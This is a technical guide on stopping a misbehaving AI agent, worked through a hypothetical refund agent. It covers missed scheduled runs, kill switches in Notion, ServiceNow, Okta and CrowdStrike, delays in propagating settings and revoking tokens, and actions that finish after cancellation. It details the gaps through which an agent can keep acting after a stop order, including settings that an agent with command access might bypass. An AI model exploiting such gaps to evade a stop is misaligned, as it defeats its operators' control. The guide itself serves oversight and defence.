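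Anthropic warns that a cloud task set for exactly 02:00 may start several minutes late. If the administrator finds no run at 02:03, the job may not have begun yet, and pausing it then could still prevent all 600 refunds.

### Resuming after three missed nights

Suppose the administrator pauses the schedule at 02:10 on Monday, and a colleague turns it back on at 09:00 on Thursday. The jobs due on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday never started. If the scheduler replays all three, the retailer will immediately start issuing 1,800 more refunds. At 8 a minute, they would take 3 hours and 45 minutes.

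If a job's catch-up setting is on, Airflow creates a run for every missed period, including periods missed because somebody turned the job off, and works through the runs in order. Catch-up is off by default, and with it off the colleague would release one run of 600. An organisation can change that default for all its jobs, so the administrator should check both the job's own setting and the organisation's.

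The Kubernetes documentation is less clear. It warns that when an operator resumes a job that has no starting deadline, "the missed Jobs are scheduled immediately", which could mean all three missed jobs. Engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, were unsure how to read this in May 2025, and one of them confirmed in *Investigate startingDeadlineSeconds setting for kubernetes CronJobs* that only one job starts, however many were missed. For the retailer, that means 600 refunds on Thursday morning instead of 1,800.

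A starting deadline, which limits how late a job may begin, can prevent even that one. With a deadline of one hour, Kubernetes would skip the 02:00 job when the colleague resumed the schedule at 09:00. The next refunds would go out on Friday at 02:00, so the retailer would have most of a day to check the price list.

Temporal doesn't automatically run the jobs missed on the paused nights, but an operator can order a backfill, which runs everything that would have started in a chosen period. The operator can run the missed jobs one after another or all at once. A backfill of the three nights would again release 1,800 refunds.

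Shutting down the scheduler can have a different result from pausing the schedule. By default, Temporal will still start a job up to a year late if its service was down at the scheduled time. If the retailer shut Temporal down for three nights, the three missed jobs would come due when it restarted. Under the default overlap rule, Temporal would start one job and skip the others while that job was running. If the retailer had chosen to queue every run, Temporal would run all three in turn.

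Claude's desktop app has a similar problem. Its local tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, but Anthropic says that when the computer wakes, the app checks the last seven days for missed runs and starts a single catch-up run for the most recent one. An employee who tried to stop a task by closing the laptop could therefore start it again by opening the lid. Setting the task itself to Paused is safer.

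Counting runs may also give the wrong number of refunds. The 1,800 figure is based on each run handling one night's 600 complaints. If the job pays every outstanding complaint, a single catch-up run could issue all 1,800 refunds, even in Kubernetes. With Airflow's catch-up on, the second and third runs might pay the same customers again, unless the job checks who has already been paid. Airflow's documentation advises leaving catch-up off for jobs that don't limit each run to its own period.

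Some of those refunds may be correct and overdue, so discarding the missed runs can also be wrong. The retailer should decide what to do with the missed runs before anyone resumes the schedule. It could correct the price list, release one night's refunds during working hours, and compare the amounts with the complaints before releasing the rest.

### A paused agent that rejects the order to stop

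Notion, a workspace application for documents and databases, lets customers build Custom Agents that run on a schedule or when something changes. Notion's *Disable or re-enable an agent in a space* describes an interface that organisation administrators can use to turn one of these agents off. The interface reports the administrator's decision separately from whether the agent can run:

| Field | What it means |
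|---|---|
| `admin_status` | Whether an administrator has set the agent to active or disabled |
| `run_status` | Whether the agent can run right now |
| `paused_reason` | Why the agent is paused, if it is |

An order to disable an active agent normally sets the first field to "disabled" and the second to "paused", and records in the third that the pause came from the workspace settings. Repeating the order changes nothing, so an administrator who is unsure whether it worked can safely send it again.

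But Notion rejects the order if the agent is already paused for certain other reasons, such as running out of credits (the units in which Notion charges for AI work), reaching a limit on runs or failures, or losing access to a tool. The interface returns an error, and the agent stays paused only for the original reason, with no administrative stop in place.

Suppose the refund agent runs on Notion and uses up its credits at 01:45. At 01:50 the administrator tries to disable it and gets an error, then sees "paused" on the status page and concludes that the agent is off. No refunds go out at 02:00. On Thursday, a colleague unaware of the incident adds credits so other agents can work. The refund agent could then start at 02:00 on Friday with the same wrong price list.

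Notion's general help page on credits says Custom Agents pause "until credits reset or an admin adds more credits". This suggests that an agent may restart without anybody turning it back on, though the page doesn't say so explicitly. Notion resets the credits included with its business plans every month, and customers can turn on Auto Adjust, which buys more credits automatically when usage approaches the limit. Either could remove the reason for the pause without anyone deciding that the agent was safe.

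Notion advises resolving the other condition first. For an agent that is out of credits, this means making it able to run before disabling it, which is awkward during an incident. If the credits arrived at 01:59, the administrator would have one minute to disable the agent before its nightly job at 02:00.

Notion's *Manage Custom Agents with the Admin API* describes two other controls that may avoid this. An administrator can pause every agent in the workspace, or delete the refund agent, whose setup Notion keeps for later recovery. Pausing every agent also stops healthy ones, but a workspace ban on Custom Agents overrides an individual agent's settings. Notion doesn't say whether deletion works on an agent that is out of credits, so the administrator should check the response.

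A related mistake can happen when someone turns an agent back on. If an administrator has disabled the agent and the workspace is over its credit limit, enabling the agent removes the administrative stop, but the credit limit keeps it paused. A colleague might try this, see that nothing runs, and give up, leaving the credit limit as the only thing stopping the agent. Before anyone adds credits, the colleague should disable the agent again if possible, or use one of the workspace controls.

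Notion's separate fields are still useful because a single "paused" label wouldn't show whether someone chose to stop the agent or credits ran out. An administrator who wants a lasting stop should look for "disabled" in the first field as well as "paused" in the second. Notion says that disabling an agent stops its triggers from firing, but doesn't say what happens to a run that has already begun.

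### ServiceNow's automatic kill switch

ServiceNow uses the term "kill switch" for a control that works over days. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) says the control detects a trigger that keeps starting the same agent on the same records, such as a single support ticket. ServiceNow says it aims to avoid charging customers for this useless activity.

The check runs once a day and looks back over three days. By default, a trigger is in breach if at least 25 records each start the agent five times in 24 hours. ServiceNow sends a warning email on the first day of a breach, a stronger one on the second, and a final warning on the third. In "enforce" mode, it also deactivates the trigger on the third day. The default mode, "warn_only", never deactivates triggers.

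If each start issued a refund, a breach at the minimum level would mean 125 refunds a day. Over three days, 25 customers would receive 15 refunds each, or 375 in all, before enforce mode stopped the trigger. In the default mode, the refunds would continue until somebody acted on the emails.

The retailer's nightly job would never set off the alarm, even if every refund amount were wrong, because it issues 600 refunds to 600 different customers and each record starts the agent only once. A trigger that refunded the same 24 orders 100 times each in a day would not set it off either, because 24 is below the minimum number of records. An operator can change these thresholds, but the check would still look for repetition rather than wrong payments.

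Turning a deactivated trigger back on also resets the count. If the fault remains, the next check counts as the first day, and the trigger can run for another full cycle before enforce mode deactivates it again.

For an urgent stop, ServiceNow describes separate manual steps for stopping current runs and preventing new ones. If the ordinary cancel button fails, an administrator can open the execution plans table, which lists the agents' runs, select those marked "In Progress", and cancel the stuck ones. To prevent new runs, the administrator deactivates or deletes the trigger and switches the agent's status to off.

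ServiceNow lists cancelling the runs before deactivating the trigger. This order suits a nightly job because the next run is almost a day away. An agent that starts whenever a customer sends a complaint needs its trigger deactivated first, so that new complaints can't start more runs while the administrator cancels the existing ones.

### Events and manual starts

Pausing a schedule may not block every way of starting the job. Airflow and Temporal, for example, both let people start a run manually while the schedule is paused. This is useful for testing a repair, but an employee who notices that the nightly refunds are missing could run the job and issue all 600. In Temporal, the administrator can attach a note when pausing the schedule to explain why nobody should start it manually.

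Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* describes agents that combine a recurring schedule with triggers that respond to workspace changes. Disabling the whole agent stops all of its triggers, while deleting only the recurring one would leave the others active. ChatGPT's tasks can respond to a new email, a Slack message or activity on GitHub. Together, a user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day.

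In Claude's cloud tasks, deleting the token that lets another program start a task removes that trigger immediately, but removing a schedule or a GitHub trigger takes effect only after the user saves the change. An administrator who clicks the delete icon beside a schedule and closes the window without saving leaves the schedule in place.

Claude's cloud tasks can also stop and restart without an administrator's order. If a task's connection to GitHub expires, Anthropic skips its runs for up to 72 hours, and the task resumes by itself if somebody reconnects the account in that time. After 72 hours the task turns off, and a person has to turn it back on. As with Notion's credits, the administrator should still pause the task even if it isn't running.

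### Duplicate schedules

Two schedules can start the same work, and pausing one has no effect on the other. Kubernetes can prevent a scheduled job from overlapping with its own earlier run, but not with a job from a separate schedule. If the retailer moved the refund job to a new system last month and forgot to remove the old schedule, both would start at 02:00. If staff paused only the new one, the old one would still send out 600 refunds.

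In rare cases, Kubernetes may also start two jobs for one scheduled time. Its documentation therefore recommends jobs that have the same result whether they run once or twice. The refund job, for example, would need to check whether the customer has already received the money before sending it.

Sharing a task can also create copies. A ChatGPT user can send a colleague a link to a task, and the colleague can schedule a separate copy in another account. Changes to the original don't affect the copy, and deleting the shared link doesn't remove it. The copy uses the colleague's own app connections, so revoking the first user's access wouldn't stop it either.

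Deleting the conversation in which a user created a task may not delete the task. In ChatGPT, it only pauses the task, which a user can later resume from the Scheduled page. In Gemini Spark, it also deletes all of the task's schedules. An administrator who is used to one product could easily misjudge what deletion does in the other.

### Schedules that the agent made

An agent may be able to schedule tasks itself. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes three tools that let Claude create, list and delete scheduled tasks within a Claude Code session. A session can hold up to 50 of these tasks. A worker that had trouble reaching the payment service might schedule a retry for 02:30, and that task would not appear among the cloud tasks on Anthropic's website.

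Pressing the Escape key cancels the next step of a loop whose timing Claude chooses, but it doesn't cancel tasks that a user asked Claude to schedule. Closing the session stops those tasks from firing. If somebody later resumes the session, perhaps to investigate the incident, Claude Code restores most of the tasks that haven't expired. An investigator should therefore read a saved copy of the conversation or turn the scheduler off before resuming the session.

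Waiting for these tasks to expire is not a safe alternative, because a recurring task lasts seven days and then fires one last time before it deletes itself.

Claude Tag lets a team give Claude work in a shared chat channel, and anybody in the channel can list or disable the channel's scheduled jobs. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, these jobs keep running if their creator leaves the organisation, but stop if somebody removes the creator from the channel. An administrator who closes a former employee's account should therefore also check the channel's jobs.

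Users can pause many of these tasks by asking the agent, but the administrator should confirm the result on the product's schedule page. For tasks inside a Claude Code session, setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` turns off the scheduler and removes its tools. This doesn't affect the cron entry on the retailer's third machine, which that machine's administrator has to delete separately.

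## Getting the stop to every machine and cutting off credentials

Blocking a tool or pausing a schedule changes a stored setting. A worker carries on until that change reaches it, or reaches something it depends on. The retailer's four workers run on two companies' computers, so this could take a few seconds for some and over an hour for others. Until then, each worker issues 2 refunds a minute.

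### Four ways to deliver a stop order

A central control service can push the order to every worker over a connection that is already open, usually within seconds. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries web traffic for other businesses, reports a change that began spreading through its network at 08:47 and had reached all of it by 08:48. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a customer's new setting normally reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds. A stop order must also reach the other 10%, and a machine that is offline may miss it. The control service should therefore ask each worker to acknowledge the order, and list any worker that hasn't done so as still running.

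With polling, each worker checks the control service for new instructions at regular intervals. If the workers check every 10 minutes, a worker can receive the stop order up to 10 minutes late, or 5 minutes late on average. The four workers could issue up to 80 refunds in 10 minutes. A worker that can't reach the control service usually keeps following its last instructions.

A shared gateway is a program that receives every call from the workers and checks it against the current rules before passing it on. The administrator changes the rule once, at the gateway, and the workers need no new instructions. The gateway adds a step to every call. A worker that loses contact with the gateway can't issue refunds if it has no other route to the payment service.

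The control service can also give each worker a permission, often called a lease, that expires unless the service renews it. To stop a worker, the service does not renew its lease. With a five-minute lease, the worker could issue up to 10 more refunds before the lease expires. Zhu and Wang note that short-lived, regularly renewed credentials limit how long an agent can keep its authority after its controller is lost. The payment service or the gateway should check the lease, because a faulty worker might keep running after its lease expires.

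| Method | Longest delay | What happens if the worker loses contact |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed message | Usually seconds | The worker continues until somebody resends the order |
| Polling | One full interval | The worker normally continues with its old instructions |
| Shared gateway | The time it takes to change the gateway's rule | Calls through the gateway fail |
| Lease | The time left on the lease | The permission lapses on schedule |

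### Continuing or halting without contact

A worker with no network connection can't issue refunds, but one that has lost the control service and can still reach the payment service is dangerous. The developer has to decide in advance whether a worker in that state should continue (fail open) or halt (fail closed).

Halting is usually better for the refund agent, because the retailer can send refunds late but may never recover wrong ones. An agent that passes urgent alarms to doctors should probably continue, because a missed alarm could do more harm than a wrong one.

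Another option is to keep using the last good configuration. Cloudflare adopted this approach, which it calls "fail stale", after two outages in late 2025. When no old configuration is available, it chooses between failing open and failing closed. Failing stale suits a filter that detects automated traffic, since yesterday's filter is nearly as good as today's, but it works badly for a stop order because a disconnected worker would keep following the last instruction it received, which was to issue refunds.

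The retailer could limit how long a worker can keep running on old instructions. If a worker must halt after five minutes without contact, a brief network fault won't interrupt customers, and a worker that loses contact can issue at most 10 more refunds. The gateway needs a similar limit because it can also lose contact with the service that supplies its rules.

### Claude Code's hourly check

In Claude Code, for example, the owner of an organisation's account can write a rule on Anthropic's website, such as one that denies the refund tool. According to Anthropic, Claude Code fetches these server-managed settings when a session starts and then checks for changes every hour.

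Suppose the retailer's workers run on Claude Code and one of them checked at 01:49. If the administrator saves the rule at 01:50, that worker won't receive it until 02:49 and could issue 118 refunds in those 59 minutes. If all four checked just before the administrator saved the rule, they could issue almost 480 between them.

Restarting a session makes it check for new settings sooner, but the new rule may not apply immediately. By default, a session with saved settings starts with those and fetches the new ones in the background. If the fetch fails, the session keeps the saved settings and, in interactive use, shows a warning. On a machine that has never fetched settings, a session starts without them, but any policy stored on the machine still applies.

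An organisation can close this gap with the setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code wait for fresh settings at startup and exit if it can't get them. But then nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is unreachable. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement on some business logins.

The stricter setting applies only at startup. In a session that is already running, a failed hourly check leaves the old settings in place. The same is true for organisations that deliver settings through their own gateway instead of Anthropic's server. Claude Code refuses to start if it can't reach the gateway, but a running session continues. A complete loss of contact with Anthropic would probably stop the worker anyway, because it would lose the model too, so the greater risk is a fault that blocks the settings but not the model.

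Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a change. Most settings apply without a restart, but a few, such as the model, take effect only at the next launch. An organisation can require a minimum version of Claude Code, but this only prevents an old version from starting, so a worker that has been running since October would keep running.

### Sessions that the rule never reaches

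Some sessions never receive server-managed settings. The table combines the exceptions listed on two of Anthropic's documentation pages. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, runs on Claude Code.

| Session | Why the rule doesn't arrive | What can reach the session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag, in a chat channel | It receives no server-managed settings | Claude Tag's own admin settings |
| Cowork on a user's computer | It never fetches settings from the admin website | A policy on that computer, unless Cowork runs in a full virtual machine |
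| Cowork on Anthropic's machines | It never fetches them and has no device policy to read | Neither kind of managed setting |
| A job that uses a Claude Console key | The key belongs to a separate organisation | A settings file on the machine, or a login token from the right organisation |
| A session that gets its key from a helper script | This kind of key doesn't trigger the fetch | A settings file on the machine |
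| A session that uses another model provider or a custom address | It skips the fetch | A settings file on the machine |

The Console key is the most likely to cause the retailer trouble, because it suits programs that run unattended. If the three local workers use one, the administrator could save the rule, wait an hour, and find that only the cloud worker has stopped issuing refunds.

The administrator might instead copy a settings file to each machine, but this can fail too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally uses only the highest-ranking source that contains a policy, and server-managed settings rank above files. If the retailer already sends its workers even one unrelated setting from the website, Claude Code ignores the file's new rule denying the refund tool and gives no warning. An organisation can avoid this by configuring Claude Code in advance to merge its sources. Even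 without merging, recent versions apply entries in `deniedMcpServers`, the list of blocked tool servers, from any source an administrator controls.

A file on the retailer's machines doesn't reach a cloud session that Anthropic hosts. That session needs the server-managed rule, so the administrator may have to send the stop through both the file and the rule.

Anthropic's pages also conflict on whether an owner can send a rule to only part of the organisation. The page on server-managed settings says that they apply to every user and that the product doesn't yet support separate settings for groups. The broader page on managed settings says that Enterprise customers can give each group its own configuration. A retailer that wants to stop agents in customer service but not in the wholesale department should find out which is true before an incident.

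### Changes that wait for a person

Some server-managed changes need the approval of the person using Claude Code. These include any new hook, some environment variables, and settings that could weaken the sandbox. In an interactive session, the user sees a dialog, and the change applies only after they accept it. If they reject it, Claude Code exits. If the session can't show the dialog, it keeps the last settings the user approved.

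A rule denying a tool isn't on Anthropic's list of changes that need approval. But adding a new hook in the same update may delay the rule, because Anthropic describes the delivered settings as waiting for approval together. At 01:50, the administrator should send the denial by itself and add the hook later.

Sessions that run without a person can't show the dialog, so they apply such changes for the current run without asking. An unattended session might therefore apply an update within the hour, while one that an employee left open on a laptop waits until morning.

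To check one machine, the administrator can run `claude doctor`, which reports whether the server-managed settings loaded, failed to load, or never applied to that session. But Anthropic calls these settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and warns that a user can bypass them without administrator rights on a computer the organisation doesn't manage. An agent that can run commands from that user's account might be able to do the same, so the retailer also needs a control outside the worker.

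### Okta's three manual steps

The access token is one such control, because the payment service can refuse it whatever the worker's settings are. Many companies issue tokens through an identity provider, which manages logins and permissions for their software. Okta, one of the large identity providers, uses the term "kill switch" for three things that an administrator disables by hand:

1. the agent's record
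2. the application linked to it
3. the authorisation server, which issues its tokens

With all three disabled, the agent can't get a new token. But Okta warns that tokens the agent already holds stay valid until they expire, unless an administrator also revokes them. Following only the three steps would therefore leave the cloud worker with up to an hour of access.

The hour may start later than 01:50. If the administrator finishes the third step at 01:53, the worker might have obtained a new token just before then. That token would last until 02:53, by which time the worker could have issued 126 refunds since the original order. The administrator should disable the three components before revoking the existing tokens, so that the worker can't replace a revoked token with a new one.

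Disabling the authorisation server may also affect other agents that get tokens from it. If the wholesale department shares that server, its agents will probably lose access as their tokens run out. The retailer can avoid this by giving the refund agent a separate authorisation server.

Okta's switch does not trigger automatically, even when monitoring software detects that an agent has broken a rule. Okta plans automatic triggers but has not released them, and advises customers who need a fast response to set up alerts and written instructions for staff. If an alert arrives at night, the delay may include the time it takes to wake someone.

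### Tokens that a service checks by itself

Revoking a token changes the issuer's records. Whether this stops the next refund depends on how the payment service checks the token.

Some tokens are only a reference number, so the payment service has to look up with the issuer what the number allows. If it does this every time, revocation takes effect on the next request. Other tokens are self-contained and list the agent's permissions, an expiry time, and a digital signature that shows the issuer created them. The payment service can check the signature and the time without contacting anyone. This is faster, but the service can't distinguish a revoked token from a valid one unless it also receives a list of revoked tokens.

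*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes this as a choice between speed and control.

Under the 2026 proposal, systems usually ask a central service whether a token is still valid, which adds delay but lets an operator revoke the token at short notice. The proposal's alternative is to make every token expire after about five minutes, so that a revoked agent fails when it next tries to renew. This shorter lifetime would reduce the cloud worker's maximum from 120 refunds to 10.

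Even a service that checks tokens with the issuer may store the result for a while to save time. If the payment service stores each result for five minutes, a worker whose token it checked just before the revocation could issue another 10 refunds. The retailer should ask its payment provider how long it stores these results, since the administrator's screen won't show this.

Tokens that agents pass to one another are harder to revoke. In some designs, an agent can make a more limited copy of its token for a helper without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know the copy exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation down a chain of such tokens "largely unsolved". One remedy is to record in each token which token it came from, so the payment service can check the whole chain. An administrator could then cancel one helper's token or a whole branch, but longer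 chains would take longer to check.

Another remedy is to tell every service that accepts the token about the revocation. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has a protocol for this called the Shared Signals Framework. It works in close to real time, but only with services that have adopted it.

An operator can also limit how many times a token works. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends this because a fast agent can do a lot of damage before its token expires. If each of the retailer's tokens allowed 20 refunds, the cloud worker could issue at most 20 more after losing the ability to get new tokens, however fast it worked.

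The system has to keep the count in one place, or two copies of the same token could each be used to issue 20 refunds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with two purchasing agents that share a limit. The system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step, so that the two agents can't both claim the last item. Revoking a token doesn't erase data the agent has already read or cancel a refund request it has already submitted.

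### Blocking access to the model

An administrator can also cut the worker off from its language model. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, released such a control, called AI Kill Switch, on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, either CrowdStrike's or another company's.

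EconoTimes reports that CrowdStrike was still developing controls for endpoints (the computers where agents run), cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers. The company planned to add endpoint termination soon but gave no date. CrowdStrike made a broader claim in its announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), that a defender can end the agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. But CrowdStrike (2026) itself summarises the release as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment, which supports EconoTimes's narrower account.

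Suppose the administrator uses such a switch on the three local workers at 01:50. A worker whose model has just requested a refund can still issue it, so if each worker has one request pending, 3 more refunds go out. After that, the workers have no model to choose their next action. The cron entry's script doesn't use a model, so its 5 retries still run at 02:00. The cloud worker also continues unless its model traffic passes through the connected gateway.

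The switch can also fail if the agent has a backup model from another vendor and the gateway handles only the first vendor's traffic. To prevent this, the retailer would have to send every model connection through the gateway and block direct connections.

The gateway may eventually do more than block models. In September, when CrowdStrike's gateway was in early testing, SiliconANGLE reported that it would apply a company's rules to every AI call, including connections to tool servers. With a rule at the gateway, the retailer could block refunds while still letting the workers answer customers. The gateway was generally available by the time CrowdStrike launched the switch.

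In a comment that Slashdot reproduces, Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described a kill switch as "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Kaushik added that the switch's value depends on how quickly someone notices the problem, which systems it covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the security system itself.

### How long the whole stop takes

The administrator can work out the longest time the agent could keep acting. They start by listing each path through which a refund can be sent, such as a local worker's calls through the gateway.

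A path closes when the fastest control that fully covers it takes effect. The whole stop takes as long as the slowest path takes to close. The number of refunds that can still go out through each path is its refund rate multiplied by its closing time.

Suppose the retailer's three local workers send every payment call through a shared gateway that applies a new rule within 5 seconds. The cloud worker connects directly to the payment service, which checks the worker's self-contained token without contacting the issuer. At 01:50, the administrator blocks any renewal of the token.

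| Path | Controls that fully cover it | Path closes after | Refunds after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three local workers | Gateway (5 seconds), token expiry (up to 60 minutes) | 5 seconds | About 0.5 |
| Cloud worker | Token expiry (up to 60 minutes) | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 120 |

The whole stop therefore takes up to an hour, although three of the four workers stop almost immediately. A gateway that reacted in 1 second instead of 5 would prevent less than half a refund on average, while shortening the tokens' lifetime to five minutes would prevent up to 110. The cloud worker's helper agent and the cron entry, which also rely on tokens, could add as many as 35 refunds that the gateway wouldn't block.

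A control counts only if it covers every use of the path. If a local worker can run a shell command that contacts the payment service directly, the gateway doesn't cover that command, so the administrator should list it as another path. That path would stay open until the token expired.

The stated delay should also be the worst case, measured from the moment someone gives the order. If one step must finish before another begins, their delays add up, as with Okta's three minutes of manual work and the 60-minute token. A control with an unknown delay doesn't limit how long the agent can keep running. If the cloud worker could still renew its token, for instance, it could continue past the 60 minutes until somebody found another way to stop it.

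Two controls that depend on the same system shouldn't count as independent protection. If the retailer has a gateway and a pushed stop message that both need the same login service, a failure of that service could prevent the administrator from using either.

### When the stop system fails

A stop system is software too, and it can cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. One of its changes didn't work with an internal testing tool that nobody needed at the time, so staff turned the tool off with a kill switch.

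The staff had used this switch successfully before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied it to a rule that starts another set of rules. Cloudflare explains that the software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the result the rule would have produced and failed when it found none. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and almost every request to their sites returned an error.

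The change spread everywhere within about a minute. Staff responded to automated alerts by declaring an incident at 08:50, but didn't reverse the change until 09:11. Service returned a minute later. The faulty code had gone unnoticed for years. A similar fault in the retailer's gateway might stop the refunds, but it could also interrupt the wholesale department's payments and the lookups the administrator needs for the investigation.

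Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on its 12 June 2025 outage, which also disrupted Ventrata's checkout and payments. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the software that checks whether requests to its cloud services comply with its policies. The new code came with a "red button" for turning it off.

At about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the system and spread around the world within seconds, making Service Control crash repeatedly in every region. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had the red button ready after about 25. Rolling it out took up to another 15 minutes and finished about 40 minutes after the outage began. An agent issuing 8 refunds a minute could issue up to 120 during a 15-minute rollout.

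The red button stopped the crashes, but recovery was slower in one large region, where so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they relied on. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The retailer should therefore restart its workers one at a time after a stop.

After the outage, Google planned to make Service Control fail open, so that requests would continue if a check broke. This makes sense for checks on how much a customer uses a service. But if the retailer's gateway did the same, a fault in the check that enforces the stop would let the refunds through.

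The two outages also point to a conflict between speed and caution. According to Cloudflare's 2026 account of the repairs, the company now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. A rollout that takes hours is too slow for a stop order, but a short trial may be acceptable. If the retailer stopped one local worker first and waited 10 seconds before stopping the other three, the wait would allow about 1 extra refund but could reveal a fault before the order reached every worker.

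People may also lose access to the controls. Cloudflare found that its own security systems had kept staff from tools they needed during the December outage and an earlier one on 18 November. In the November outage, the service that Cloudflare's login page used to check whether visitors were human also failed, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings. Cloudflare has since built backup ways for staff to get into 18 key services.

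Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost it along with the services it monitored. If the retailer's gateway, login service and alerts all run in one data centre, a fault there could leave the cloud worker issuing refunds with nobody able to see or stop it. The administrator needs a second way to reach the payment service's security page, from a different network and with a login that doesn't depend on the data centre.

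## Stopping actions already under way

A stop order that reaches every worker can still arrive in the middle of a refund. Suppose each of the three local workers is processing one refund at 01:50. The code carrying out each refund determines whether the customer gets the money, because software often can't interrupt an action from outside without ending the whole program.

### How a cancelled refund can still go out

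Agent frameworks, the code libraries from which developers build harnesses, generally rely on cooperative cancellation. This is a request to stop that works only if the running code notices and obeys it. One of the three refunds could outlast such a request like this:

1. At 01:49:58, the worker's main program hands the refund to a background thread and waits for the result. The thread starts by looking up the order, which takes four seconds.
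2. At 01:50:00, the administrator cancels the run. The main program checks for cancellations while it waits, so it stops waiting.
3. At 01:50:01, the administrator's screen shows the run as cancelled.
4. At 01:50:02, the thread finishes the lookup. Its code contains no check for cancellations, so it sends the refund, and the payment service pays the customer.

The main program has stopped, but the administrator takes "cancelled" to mean that no money will move. A developer could add a check to the thread's code just before it sends the refund, since a check at the start of the lookup would have come too early.

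Python tools are easier to cancel if they are written in an asynchronous style, in which a tool returns control to a central loop whenever it has to wait, and the loop can cancel it then. When Khan ran the same tool both ways, the asynchronous version stopped cleanly, while the version on a thread still completed its action after being cancelled. In Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript on servers, even the asynchronous version finished, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt an operation it has started. The stop button looks the same for all of these tools, so the administrator has to ask the developer which kind of code each one uses.

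### What MCP and A2A allow

If the refund tool runs in a separate server, the harness has to pass the stop request on to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* states that servers should stop a cancelled request but "MAY ignore cancellation notifications" in some cases, including when "The request cannot be cancelled". The server's developer decides when that is true, so a payments server could follow the standard and still finish every refund it had accepted.

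The harness may never show the administrator whether the server stopped the refund or paid it. A server that cancels a request should send no response to it, and the harness should ignore any response that arrives after it asks for the cancellation. If the refund succeeds at 01:50:02, the harness may therefore discard the confirmation.

Cancellation can also happen by accident. When a harness reaches a server over the web, it cancels a request by closing that request's connection. The Model Context Protocol requires the server to treat any loss of that connection as a cancellation, so a network fault could interrupt a correct refund halfway. A timeout could do the same, because the harness should cancel a request that times out and stop waiting for it.

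Cancelling a task under A2A is also only a request. Under either protocol, the retailer should check the payment service's list for the refund before telling anyone it didn't happen.

### Stopping at once or at a safe point

Immediate cancellation can stop code partway through a change. The alternative is to let the code run to a safe point, where stopping leaves nothing half-changed. For the refund agent, the gap between two refunds is a safe point. Waiting for it would let each worker complete at most one more refund, which takes about 30 seconds.

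The delay depends on where the developer puts the check. If the nightly job checked for cancellations only after each batch of 50, as many as 50 more refunds could go out. Joshi compares checking once per step with checking before every tool call and every request to the model. Checking once per step adds little overhead but can let a tool start after the stop. The second option prevents this but requires more checks.

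The wait also needs a time limit, since faulty code may never reach its safe point. On Unix-like computers, an administrator can first send a signal that lets a program tidy up, then send one that the program can't catch or ignore. The retailer might allow ten seconds between the two signals.

Joshi's harness can respond to a stop request by recording a command as aborted while it is still running. In one test, Joshi started a 30-second command and after 4 seconds pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in 3 of 3 trials. The harness waited for it to finish and then exited with code 0, which conventionally means success.

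A timeout failed in a similar way in one run. The harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command finished its work and kept the run open for 45 seconds.

Force-killing the harness worked better. When Joshi did this 4 seconds into the command, the command also ended in all 3 trials. After the restart, the harness reported to the model that the outcome was unknown and that it should check, which was more accurate than reporting "aborted". All these tests used one private harness in a mode that handles a single request and exits, so they can't show how common the problem is.

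A child process can keep running after its harness ends, as Joshi saw after crashes in other harnesses. The operating system can place a program and the programs it starts in one process group, which an administrator can kill all at once. If a refund worker has started an email script, for example, killing their group ends both.

A group kill misses any program that has left the group, as many background services do when they start. It also stops any healthy work in the group, such as a report that the worker began an hour earlier.

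### Khan's tests of six frameworks

To find out whether these failures came from the frameworks themselves, Khan built the smallest workflow that could reveal each one. The workflows used ordinary functions instead of a language model, so a model's unpredictable choices couldn't affect the result. Each effect was a line added to a log, so the log showed when the effect happened and how many times. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test, and every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

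| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | Finished action repeated on resuming | Action finished after cancellation | Action finished after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
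| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but it reported the timeout only afterwards |

The first column covers parallel actions. While one branch of a workflow pauses for an employee to approve a voucher, another may be about to issue a refund. In all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, only the branch awaiting approval stopped. The other branch's action went ahead, so the employee could no longer prevent it with a rejection. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

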